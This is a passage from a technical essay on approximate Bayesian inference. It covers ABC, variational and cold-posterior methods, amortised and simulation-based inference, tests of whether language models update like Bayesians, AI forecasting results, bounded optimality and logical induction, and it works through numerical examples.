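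### Exact inference for another model

Some scientific models can simulate data but can't compute the probability of any particular dataset. *Approximate Bayesian computation* (ABC) handles them by drawing parameter values from the prior, simulating data with those values, and keeping the values if the simulated data are within some tolerance of the real data. A tolerance of zero would give the exact posterior, but almost no simulation would match the real data exactly.

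Wilkinson (2008), in *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results*, proved that the method is exact for a slightly different model, in which

observed data = simulator output + random error.

Suppose the program measures the gap between the real and simulated data, then keeps the simulation with probability proportional to the density of an error equal to that gap. The chance of keeping a setting, averaged over its simulations, is then proportional to the probability of the real data under the model with that error added. The program draws settings from the prior, so the ones it keeps follow that model's posterior. The usual cut-off corresponds to an error that is uniformly distributed within the tolerance.

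For example, with a standard normal prior, standard normal noise in the simulator and an observed value of 2, the simulator's own posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5. If the program accepts simulations with a probability that follows a normal curve with variance 1, it gets mean 0.67 and variance 0.67. These values are correct if the measuring instrument adds an error with variance 1, and in that case the simulator's own posterior is overconfident because it ignores the error.

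This result is useful because it lets scientists check the tolerance against what they know about their instruments. Wilkinson thinks a sharp cut-off is usually a poor description of measurement error and recommends a more realistic curve. But if the tolerance is chosen only for speed, the answer is exact only under an assumption about measurement error that the scientists have no reason to make. Comparing summaries of the data that leave out relevant information adds a further error of unknown size.

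### Can a variational answer be its own target?

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, go further. They start from an old result that the exact posterior is the distribution q that minimises

average under q of (−log likelihood) + KL(q‖prior).

The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. Variational inference minimises the same quantity over a smaller family of distributions. By this criterion, its answer is better than that of any method that picks a different member of the family.

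They then let the user change all three parts of the problem. The user can replace the log likelihood with another loss if the model of the data is doubtful, replace KL with another divergence if the prior is doubtful, and make the family as small as the available computing power requires. Suppose five readings are 9, 10, 10, 11 and 100. A normal model with a vague prior puts the centre near the mean of 28, while a loss based on absolute distance favours the median of 10. The resulting distribution is the exact solution of the problem the user posed, not an approximation to some other posterior.

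This approach makes sense when the assumptions behind Bayes' rule are clearly false. However, an answer can be optimal for its criterion and still give the wrong probabilities, as the mean-field answer for the first house does (0.896 instead of 0.667). Knoblauch and colleagues acknowledge that their optimality result has little practical relevance if the criterion is wrong or the family is too small, and that other approximations often do better in practice. A user who redefines the target also needs another way to judge the result. The evidence Knoblauch and colleagues give is mainly that the result predicts well and, under suitable conditions, converges to the right parameters as data accumulate.

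### Cold posteriors

Experiments with Bayesian neural networks drew attention to this problem. A *cold posterior* is the exact posterior raised to the power 1/T and rescaled, with the temperature T below 1. For a normal posterior, this multiplies the variance by T. If the model is right and inference is exact, T = 1 should give the best predictions. In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that networks for classifying images and text often predicted better at much lower temperatures, and that at T = 1 they could predict worse than networks trained in the ordinary way.

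In 2021 Pavel Izmailov and colleagues got much closer to the exact posterior by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the full training data, which took an enormous amount of computation. They concluded that the effect in such experiments came largely from *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of the images. Seth Nabarro and colleagues later found that the effect can persist even with a principled model of augmentation.

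Izmailov and colleagues also found that their more accurate posteriors made worse predictions on corrupted images than ordinary training did. Suppose a corner pixel is black in every training image. The data then tell us nothing about the weights attached to it, so their posterior is the same as their prior. When noise brightens that pixel in a test image, networks drawn from the posterior respond arbitrarily. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights avoids this problem by setting these weights to zero, and many crude approximations avoid it too. Getting closer to the posterior made the predictions worse here because the prior did not suit data unlike the training set.

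Recent results suggest that the cold posterior effect has several causes. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximate methods on three image datasets without augmentation, using up to four priors for each method and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The effect varied little with the prior but greatly with the method. It was pronounced for mean-field inference, mixed for the Laplace approximation, and weak or absent for methods that train several networks and push them apart. The mean-field methods were generally the least accurate even at their best temperatures. Cheng and colleagues note that they tested only simple priors with fixed settings and had a limited tuning budget.

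James Odgers and colleagues offer a partial explanation in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026). Suppose two weights each have variance 1, their correlation is −0.9, and a prediction is their sum. The exact variance of the prediction is 0.2. Mean-field inference shrinks each weight's variance to 0.19, as in the earlier example, but this gives the prediction a variance of 0.38, which is too high. A temperature of 0.53 would correct it. For a prediction equal to the difference between the weights, the exact variance is 3.8 and mean-field inference again gives 0.38, so cooling would make that error worse.

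The effect also appears outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that lower temperatures clearly improved the scores of Bayesian agents that learn to play simple video games. It also cites a proof that temperature stops affecting predictions under certain conditions, including a large sample, but these agents start with very little data.

A low best temperature therefore shows that something is wrong, but not whether the model or the algorithm is at fault. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the method first and then tuning the temperature on held-out data. That is sensible if the aim is prediction, but it judges the result by predictive performance instead of closeness to the posterior.

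### What does "approximately Bayesian" mean?

In essays from 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argued that any method of reasoning works to the extent that it approximates Bayesian updating. Mathematical results give this view some support. Abraham Wald proved, roughly, that under certain conditions a decision rule is Bayesian for some prior, or a limit of such rules, if no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some.

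Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?* (2021), accept that many arguments favour exact Bayesian reasoning but call them "practically meaningless because our inference is approximate". They also point out that some of the rules in Wald's class are unreasonable. In their view, approximation makes modelling, inference and decisions depend on one another, because a simpler model allows more accurate inference and the decision determines which errors matter. They hope for a theory of decisions under limited computation and recommend thorough testing until one exists.

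Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2014 that approximating Bayes is often the wrong goal, and defended methods with worst-case guarantees. A standard example of such a method is a program that answers 10,000 yes/no questions using the advice of ten forecasters. It starts with equal weights and multiplies a forecaster's weight by 0.958 after each mistake. For each question, it follows one forecaster chosen at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. On average, it makes at most 108 more mistakes than the best forecaster, even if an opponent who knows the method chose all the answers in advance. The proof doesn't assume that a true model exists, so it doesn't need one to be among the hypotheses considered.

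A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that Bayes' rule also multiplies weights, and that these weights are correct for someone who believes that exactly one forecaster is informative and gives wrong answers 48.9 per cent of the time. But the guarantee doesn't require that belief, so the resemblance to Bayes' rule doesn't explain it. The number 0.958 comes from minimising the worst-case bound, and a Bayesian would have no reason to pick a forecaster at random. If a method counts as Bayesian whenever some set of beliefs would justify it, Yudkowsky's claim is hard to refute but gives little help in choosing a method.

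The philosopher Arnon Levy objects to a similar looseness in cognitive science. In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (2023), he says that "approximation" normally applies when someone deliberately accepts a less accurate solution that takes less work, when the method comes close to the correct answer (typically as close as one likes under known conditions), or both.

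Levy considers a well-known model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, in which they mentally simulate the tower "only one or a few" times. People don't usually do this as a deliberate shortcut, and the answer they get from so few simulations need not be close to the exact probability. In one experiment, people even judged it more probable that a tower would fall and its red bricks would land in front of the blue ones than that it would fall at all. He concludes that such models may describe the mind well, but don't show that it is approximately Bayesian.

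His second condition is also a reasonable test for software if we apply it to the actual run. The Gibbs sampler on the triangle at w = 100 meets the condition in the limit, but it would be misleading to call its output after 1,000 updates approximately Bayesian.

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defend using few samples as *resource rationality*, the best use of limited time and computing power. If a tower will fall with probability 0.8, five simulations estimate that probability poorly, with a standard error of 0.18. But a majority of them will correctly favour "fall" 94 per cent of the time, which may be all that someone standing next to the tower needs. Levy replies that this changes the question from whether people's beliefs are accurate to whether their thinking serves their goals. He would keep exact Bayesian reasoning as the standard for beliefs, particularly in science.

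## What can be promised for a neural network that outputs probabilities?

A neural network that outputs probabilities computes them in one pass, using weights learned from examples, without applying Bayes' rule. Whether the probabilities are approximately Bayesian therefore depends on the training. The exact posterior is the only optimum of the usual training objective, but it is hard to know how close a trained network is to that optimum.

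### Why log loss leads to the posterior

In amortised inference, a program draws a setting θ from the prior, simulates data y from the likelihood, and repeats this many times. The network receives y and outputs a distribution q(θ | y). Its *log loss* on one pair is −log q(θ | y), which is small if the network gave the true setting a high probability. Training lowers the average loss, which we can rewrite in three lines:

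average loss = average over θ and y of [−log q(θ | y)]

= average over y of [average under p(θ | y) of −log q(θ | y)]

= average over y of [entropy of p(θ | y) + KL(p(θ | y) ‖ q(θ | y))]

The second line uses the fact that the true setting of a simulated dataset is an exact draw from its posterior, which is also the basis of simulation-based calibration. In the third line, the entropy doesn't depend on the network, and the KL divergence is zero only when q is the posterior.

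A phone call from the first house has probability 0.8 if the power is out there and 0.4 if it is on. A network for this problem learns the probability of an outage after a call and the probability after no call. Its training data contain simulated outages and calls but no posterior probabilities. Yet its loss is lowest, at 0.607 nats, when it outputs the correct posteriors, 2/3 and 1/4. A network that ignores the data and always outputs 1/2 has a loss of 0.693 nats.

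In a larger problem nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because it depends on the entropy of the posterior. As with the ELBO, we can easily compare two networks by their losses, but we can't tell from either loss how much error remains.

### Four sources of error

The derivation describes the best possible network. It assumes that some setting of the weights gives the exact posterior, that training finds that setting, and that the user's data resemble the simulations. A real network can have four kinds of error.

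| Error | Cause |
|---|---|
| Approximation | The output can't take the shape of the posterior, for example one normal curve for two peaks |
| Optimisation | Training stops early, gets stuck or has too few simulations |
| Amortisation gap | One set of weights has to serve every dataset |
| Shift | The real data are unlike the simulations |

For networks that maximise the ELBO, *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) defined the amortisation gap as the part of the KL divergence that would disappear if a program optimised q separately for each dataset.

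For example, suppose θ has a standard normal prior. Half the datasets contain nine observations with standard normal noise, and half contain none. The posterior is normal with variance 0.1 or 1, so a network that outputs normal distributions can match it exactly. But if the network is too simple to change the variance between datasets, training with log loss gives it the average variance, 0.55. Its 95 per cent intervals then contain the true value almost always when there are nine observations, but only 85 per cent of the time when there are none. Overall coverage is 93 per cent, so the average hides most of the error. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) mentions one remedy, which is to start from the network's answer and optimise further for the dataset at hand, though this loses some of the network's speed.

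A shift between the training simulations and the real data is more serious. Suppose a network learns from single observations under the same prior and noise. About 99.7 per cent of its training observations lie within 4.2 of zero. If the real observation is 20, the model's posterior has mean 10 and variance 0.5, and MCMC would find it. The network was trained on almost no examples in that region and could output anything. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for amortised inference, warns that the output may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. The library can check whether real data look typical of the simulations.

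For most algorithms, whether the algorithm correctly computes what the model implies is a separate question from whether the model fits the world. These questions are connected for a neural network, because it is trained on data the model produces, and a poor model produces unsuitable data.

*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) partly restores it. By Bayes' rule, prior × likelihood / posterior equals the evidence, which is the same for every θ. After a phone call, the correct posterior gives 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.667 = 0.6 for an outage and 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.333 = 0.6 for no outage. If a network instead gives an outage a probability of 0.9, the two values are 0.44 and 2. Training can penalise this difference on real data without knowing the true θ, which pulls the network towards the model's posterior.

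The choice of loss may also matter. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) reports that networks trained to minimise KL(q‖p) performed better on shifted data than networks trained with log loss.

### Prior-data fitted networks

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, train a network to predict new data directly, without first computing a posterior over parameters. For each training example, they draw a task from a prior, generate a small dataset from it and hide some of the labels. The network predicts the hidden labels from the rest of the dataset. The prediction that minimizes expected log loss is the *posterior predictive distribution*, which averages the predictions of all possible tasks, weighted by their posterior probability. The network can match this distribution exactly only if some setting of its weights represents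 it.

In Gaussian process regression, where exact means and intervals are available, the network's were nearly indistinguishable from them. When the process had unknown settings, no exact answer was available, but the network had a lower log loss than MCMC and was at least 1,000 times faster, not counting training time.

TabPFN, a later network from the same research group, applies this design to tables of data. It was trained on millions of synthetic tables and predicts a missing column of a real table in one pass. It is meant to approximate the posterior predictive distribution under the prior that generated the synthetic tables. Nobody can compute that distribution, so accurate predictions on real tables are evidence that the prior and the training work well together, but not that the inference is close to exact.

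### Generative flow networks

Log loss needs examples drawn from the model. *Generative flow networks*, which Yoshua Bengio's group introduced in 2021, need only a way to compute the weight of a finished state. (They are also a candidate method for his Scientist AI, a proposed system that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals.) The network builds a state step by step, and one common version trains it to satisfy

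Z × probability of the steps = weight of the finished state × probability of the same steps in reverse.

The network also learns Z. If the condition holds for every sequence of steps, the probabilities of all the sequences that end in a given state add up to that state's weight divided by Z. The network therefore produces each state with exactly its posterior probability.

On the triangle at w = 3, the network can set the houses in a fixed order, so only one sequence leads to each state and the reverse probability is 1. A perfect network sets the first house to yes with probability 0.667, then the second with 0.833 and the third with 0.9, so it produces all-yes with probability 0.5. All-yes has weight 54, so Z is 54/0.5 = 108.

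The guarantee requires the condition to hold on every sequence, but training checks only some of them. Suppose w = 100 and the network almost always produces all-no and has learned Z = 1,000,000, the weight of that state. The condition then holds almost perfectly on nearly every sequence the network generates, so the training loss is close to zero even though all-yes has twice the weight of all-no. Checking random sequences would soon reveal this error if there were three houses, but not if there were fifty.

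### Overconfidence in simulation-based inference

Scientists used to fit many simulators by approximate Bayesian computation, and now they often use neural networks instead. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tests whether the resulting error bars can be trusted.

The study compared two amortised methods. Neural posterior estimation is trained with log loss, as above. Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to tell genuine pairs of θ and y from shuffled ones. If the best possible classifier assigns probability d to a pair being genuine, the posterior is the prior times d/(1 − d). For an outage and a phone call, d is 0.571, so the posterior is 0.5 × 0.571/0.429 ≈ 0.667, as before. The study also covered three *sequential* neural methods, which concentrate their simulations near the observed data, and two kinds of approximate Bayesian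 computation.

The seven test problems included particle collisions, an epidemic, gravitational waves and streams of stars. The number of simulations ranged from 1,024 to 131,072. Hermans and colleagues measured *coverage*, the share of simulated cases in which the true value falls inside the region the method reports. For a 95 per cent region, coverage should be 95 per cent.

Every method had coverage below the stated level on at least one problem. Small budgets made this worse, especially for the sequential methods, which are meant for small budgets, but a large budget did not guarantee good coverage. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage above that of a typical single network, though sometimes not enough to reach the stated level.

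Checking a sequential method also takes a lot of computation, because each test dataset needs its own simulations and training. Checking one such method took about 2,800 days of processor time on average, compared with 200 for an amortised method. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend amortised methods for sensitive applications.

They also argue that it is better for regions to be too wide than too narrow, since excluding the true value can send research in the wrong direction. This is reasonable for testing theories, but they acknowledge that even a method that always returns the prior has perfect coverage.

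*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes later remedies, including *balancing*. This requires the classifier's average outputs on genuine pairs and on shuffled pairs to add up to 1, as they do for the best possible classifier. In experiments, balanced methods were usually close to calibrated or underconfident. Balance alone can't guarantee accuracy, since a classifier that always outputs 1/2 is also balanced. Bayesian neural networks also reduced overconfidence when simulations were scarce.

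*Conformal calibration* comes with a proof that its regions contain the true value with at least a chosen probability. Suppose a program sets aside 999 simulated cases and scores the true value in each, giving a higher score when the network considers that value less plausible. For a new case, it reports a region made up of every value whose score is no higher than the 950th lowest of the 999. If the new case comes from the same simulator, its true value's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the region contains that value with probability at least 95 per cent. A bad network makes the region larger but does not weaken this guarantee.

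This is still an average over all datasets. *CP4SBI* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the threshold to the data, for example by grouping similar datasets, and obtains finite-sample guarantees for local coverage. These guarantees apply to the reported region on simulated data. They don't make the network's other probabilities correct or extend to real data that the simulator misrepresents.

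### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Language models also learn with log loss, but on text instead of simulations from a stated model. The loss is lowest when the model outputs the distribution of the next word in text like the training data. Many researchers have suggested that *in-context learning*, in which a language model learns a pattern from examples in its prompt, is approximately Bayesian inference. Without a stated prior, nobody can check this by comparing the answers with an exact posterior.

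*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests for consistency instead. It uses data whose order doesn't matter, such as tosses of one coin. For such data, a Bayesian program's prediction must stay the same on average when the program generates further data and adds them to the prompt. This is called the *martingale property*.

With a uniform prior and 7 heads in 10 tosses, the probability that the next toss is heads is 8/12 = 0.667. If the program invents an eleventh toss, the probability of heads on the toss after it becomes 9/13 if the invented toss is heads and 8/13 if it is tails. Weighted by the probability of each invented result, the average is 0.667 × 9/13 + 0.333 × 8/13 = 0.667, the same as before. A program that moved to 0.75 after heads and 0.60 after tails would average 0.70, so it would have changed its prediction without any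 new evidence. This would matter if, for instance, a drug company used a language model to fill in the missing patients in a trial.

Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

- After 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian program when they invented 25 more, but GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. With 100 invented tosses, deviations were more frequent.
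- On normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings.
- On short texts about symptoms and disease, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed.

As the number of observed tosses grew, uncertainty in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than Bayesian inference implies. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when given only a few tosses.

These results rule out exact Bayesian inference for the models tested, all of which are now old. They are weaker evidence about approximate inference. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of departing from Bayesian inference at each step, it would do so at least once in 63 per cent of runs of 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short runs and removed outliers. Passing the test would not show that a model is accurate. A program that always predicts 0.5 also passes, because its predictions are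 exactly Bayesian for someone who is certain that the coin is fair.

Later papers mostly accept that the violations occur but disagree about how much they matter. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) proposes measuring the loss they cause. If a model's predictions differ from a Bayesian's by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats, its total log loss over 100 observations is only about 1 nat higher, even if the order of the examples affects its answers. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) is more sceptical and stresses that whether a transformer, the usual design for language models, becomes a Bayesian predictor depends on its training. The design matters too. Müller and colleagues' network ignores the order of its data because they left out the part of the transformer that records input order, a part that an ordinary language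 model needs to read sentences.

Other papers try to make the behaviour more Bayesian. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) shuffles the examples and filters out invented data that violate Bayesian behaviour. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) builds on the martingale test and explains that if a model passes it and generates many long continuations of the coin tosses, the share of heads in each continuation settles to a value that varies between continuations. The distribution of these shares is a well-defined measure of the model's uncertainty about the coin, and for an exact Bayesian program it is the posterior.

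### Bounding the error of a conditional language model

A language model defines an exact distribution over texts, so we can ask how well a program samples from it under some condition. For example, safety researchers studying rare bad outputs may want to sample stories that a classifier labels toxic. The target probability of a text is its probability under the language model, times the classifier's score, divided by a constant Z. Sampling from this distribution is hard because the language model generates text from left to right, while the classifier scores only the finished text.

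*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that keeps K partial texts. At each step, the program adds a word or part of a word to each text, then copies the promising texts and drops others. A learned *twist function* estimates how well each partial text is likely to score once complete. The program's estimate of Z is unbiased however bad the twist function is, and the average of the estimate's logarithm is a lower bound on ln Z.

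An upper bound requires an exact draw from the target, as in bidirectional Monte Carlo. The program repeats the procedure with this draw as one of the K texts, which it never drops. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is again at least KL(q‖target) + KL(target‖q), where q is the distribution of the sampler's output.

For example, suppose a language model writes friendly stories 90 per cent of the time and hostile ones 10 per cent, and the classifier scores friendly stories 0.1 and hostile ones 0.9. Each kind then has a total weight of 0.09, so Z is 0.18 and half the target stories should be hostile. If the program draws one story from the language model without a twist, the lower bound on ln Z is −2.08 and the upper bound is −1.20. The gap of 0.88 is the sum of the two divergences, 0.37 and 0.51.

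Zhao and colleagues used their bounds on Z to evaluate several samplers, including some trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows results for three of them on two tasks, writing toxic stories and filling in the text before a given continuation.

| Sampler | Toxic stories: KL(q‖target) | Toxic stories: KL(target‖q) | Filling in: KL(q‖target) | Filling in: KL(target‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
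| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 1.07 | 23.9 | 8.9 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 | 1.12 | 13.3 | 4.9 |
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | 0.98 | 1.32 | 19.4 | 14.1 |

PPO is a standard method for fine-tuning language models and, like variational inference, it minimises KL(q‖target). Of the three samplers compared on toxic stories, PPO had the lowest KL(q‖target) but the highest KL(target‖q). On the second task, all three were far from the target.

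The main limitation is the need for exact draws. They are easy to get for the second task, because a program can generate a whole text and treat its ending as the given continuation. For toxic stories, the program has to generate ordinary stories until one meets the definition of toxicity, which took up to hundreds of thousands of attempts when the definition was strict. There is no upper bound for targets without available exact draws. The experiments were also limited to small language models.

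### Judging forecasts by their results

A user may only need a system's probabilities to be good forecasts, whether or not they match any posterior. A score is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probabilities they believe. Log loss is proper, by the derivation at the start of this section. With enough questions of the same kind, the forecaster with the lower log loss is closer to the true probabilities in KL divergence.

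By this standard, AI systems have improved very quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
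| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935. If this comes from a standard test, the standard error is about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a lead of about 6 points for either side. The two sides are tied within a fairly wide margin, but the data clearly exclude a gap as large as the 20 points of 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

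A second comparison suggests the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) uses a benchmark that compares AI systems with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells such people's forecasts, disputes the conclusion in *Not So Fast*. It has not found language models equal to them in its client work, though it calls this a small sample. It also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but the 2026 results no longer show that lead. Its better objection is that short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude.

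Trading profits are another kind of score. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes meeting a startup founder whose system had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Such stories are weaker evidence than tournament results, because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about them.

Scores on resolved questions show very little about how accurate forecasts of rare events are. Suppose 100 independent events each have a true probability of 1 per cent. One forecaster says 1 per cent for each, and another says 0.01 per cent. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster gets the better log loss. If the true probability is instead one in 10,000, and the first forecaster says so while the second says one in a million, the second gets the better log loss 99 per cent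 of the time. This kind of error matters most to the electricity company deciding whether to check for a rare fault that could start a fire.

Questions that take decades to resolve raise the problem of shift again. A program may do well on questions about the next three months because it finds recent news quickly and extrapolates current trends, but those skills may not help much with questions about 2060. Some questions never resolve. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that a new power station would fail within ten years, and the government therefore decides not to build it, nobody can score that forecast.

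## What standard applies when the exact answer is out of reach?

Some mathematical questions have definite answers that would take too much computation to find. For example, the digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ is either a 7 or not, but no computer could calculate it. Most people would give it a 10 per cent chance of being a 7.

Assigning a 10 per cent probability to an uncomputed digit being 7 violates the laws of probability. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction*. The probability must therefore be 1 if the digit is 7 and 0 otherwise. The exact posterior is no use as a target here, so researchers have proposed other standards.

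### The best program for a given machine

Eric Horvitz used the term *bounded optimality* in 1987 to mean making the best use of limited reasoning resources. Russell and Subramanian defined it formally in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Their definition requires a machine, a probability distribution over the situations the machine will face, and a payoff for each outcome. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that runs on the machine has a higher expected payoff.

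This standard judges programs by their results, including the effects of any delay. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would always find the best move, but it could take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a machine has three procedures for choosing an action. The fast one takes 2 seconds and has an expected payoff of 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds for 0.7. The machine can run several in turn, and at the deadline it uses the best result it has. If the deadline is known, the best choice is the procedure with the highest payoff among those that finish in time. But suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds:

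| Program | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Slow only | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Medium only | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Fast, then medium | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Fast, then slow | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

The slow procedure gives the best answers, but it finishes in time in only 30 per cent of cases. Russell and Subramanian apply the same reasoning to a mail-sorting machine that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. Its procedures are neural networks of different sizes. Russell and Subramanian also prove that if the machine learns its procedures from examples, the resulting program is, with high probability, within a small margin of the best one.

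With a richer set of programs, nobody knows how to find the best one. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must be the best at tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian admit they don't know which.

They therefore propose a looser standard, *asymptotic* bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on all sufficiently complex problems, it does at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as any other program does on the original machine. Under this standard, a single program can serve every deadline by running the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. In the example, on a machine four times as fast, this program has the 0.2 answer after half a second and the 0.7 answer after 2.75 seconds, sooner than any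 program on the original machine could.

### As accurate as any fast rival

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) starts with a bet on whether the number on a passing car, 7,614,829, is prime. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, which is 6.3 per cent here. Because 7,614,829 is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, the probability is multiplied by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, which gives 24 per cent.

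The number is 271 × 28,099. Someone with time to try every prime up to 269 would have found no divisor and raised the estimate to over 60 per cent. Dividing by 271 next would have reduced it to zero. The estimate of 24 per cent was less accurate than zero, but it was sensible for someone who could only do a little mental arithmetic.

Kosoy's definition makes this idea precise for programs that run in polynomial time. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no, and draw x from a distribution that depends on a size k. A fast program P is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if every other fast program Q satisfies

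average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k)

where ε(k) is an allowance that shrinks quickly, for example faster than any power of 1/k.

Primes are only an illustration. Fast exact tests for them exist, so the optimal estimator would always output 0 or 1. Kosoy's formal example uses a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Some of these functions have a yes/no property of the input that no fast program can guess from the output noticeably better than chance. The optimal estimator for that property always answers 1/2, with an average squared error of 1/4.

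Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under some conditions they are calibrated, so about 30 per cent of the questions given 0.3 have the answer yes, provided such questions are common enough. Adding the estimates for two incompatible events gives an estimate for the event that one or the other happens. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem nearly agree on average, so we can speak of *the* probability that the answer to a typical question is yes, even though that answer is already fixed.

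Kosoy proves that, with a suitable allowance ε, an optimal estimator exists whenever a fast program can generate random questions together with roughly unbiased estimates of their answers. For the one-way function, the program can choose the input first, record the property and then compute the output. The estimator tries every sufficiently short program on such examples and uses the one with the smallest squared error. Amortised inference uses the same approach when it trains a network on simulated data with known true values.

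However, it is hard to prove that a particular program is optimal, because the proof must show that no other fast program does better. Even the optimality of simply answering 1/2 depends on the existence of one-way functions, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

The definition also doesn't provide a useful standard for a single question, because a program can store the answer. A program that stores "not prime" for 7,614,829 makes no error on it. Kosoy proves a related result about problems in which all questions of the same size have the same answer. If such a problem has an optimal estimator that uses no stored hints, that estimator must be almost perfect, because another estimator could store the one answer needed for each size.

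### Prices that no trader can exploit

*Logical induction* assigns probabilities to individual statements, including ones that no finite calculation can check directly. Each day, a program publishes a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every statement in a formal language. A share in a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true. A slow process keeps proving theorems. Traders buy and sell at the published prices, and they must choose their trades on day n in time polynomial in n.

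A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. The program is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the theorem was proved, the amount at risk would stop growing and the trader would gain 50 cents a day. The program would therefore not be a logical inductor.

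Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one:

1. List all the polynomial-time traders, and give each a range of budgets that it cannot exceed.
2. Combine them into a single trader, with weights that shrink quickly enough to keep the total risk finite.
3. On day n, search for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

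The combined trader never gains more than 1 dollar in total. If any trader on the list could gain without limit, the combined one would too, so none can. The search in the third step always succeeds because traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between.

Several properties follow from this one criterion:

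- **Convergence.** The price of every statement settles down. If one kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever.
- **Coherence in the limit.** The final prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every disprovable one.
- **Learning ahead of proof.** If a fast program can list a series of provable statements, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 1, even if its proof takes far longer to find.
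- **Sensible ignorance.** If certain remote digits of π look random to every fast method, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents while the answer is unknown.
- **Calibration.** Among statements priced near 80 cents, about 80 per cent are true, provided that this share settles down.

The condition on calibration matters, for example, when statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each group is all true or all false for reasons nobody can predict. A price of 50 cents is then reasonable for every statement, but the share of statements that are true keeps swinging and may be far from half.

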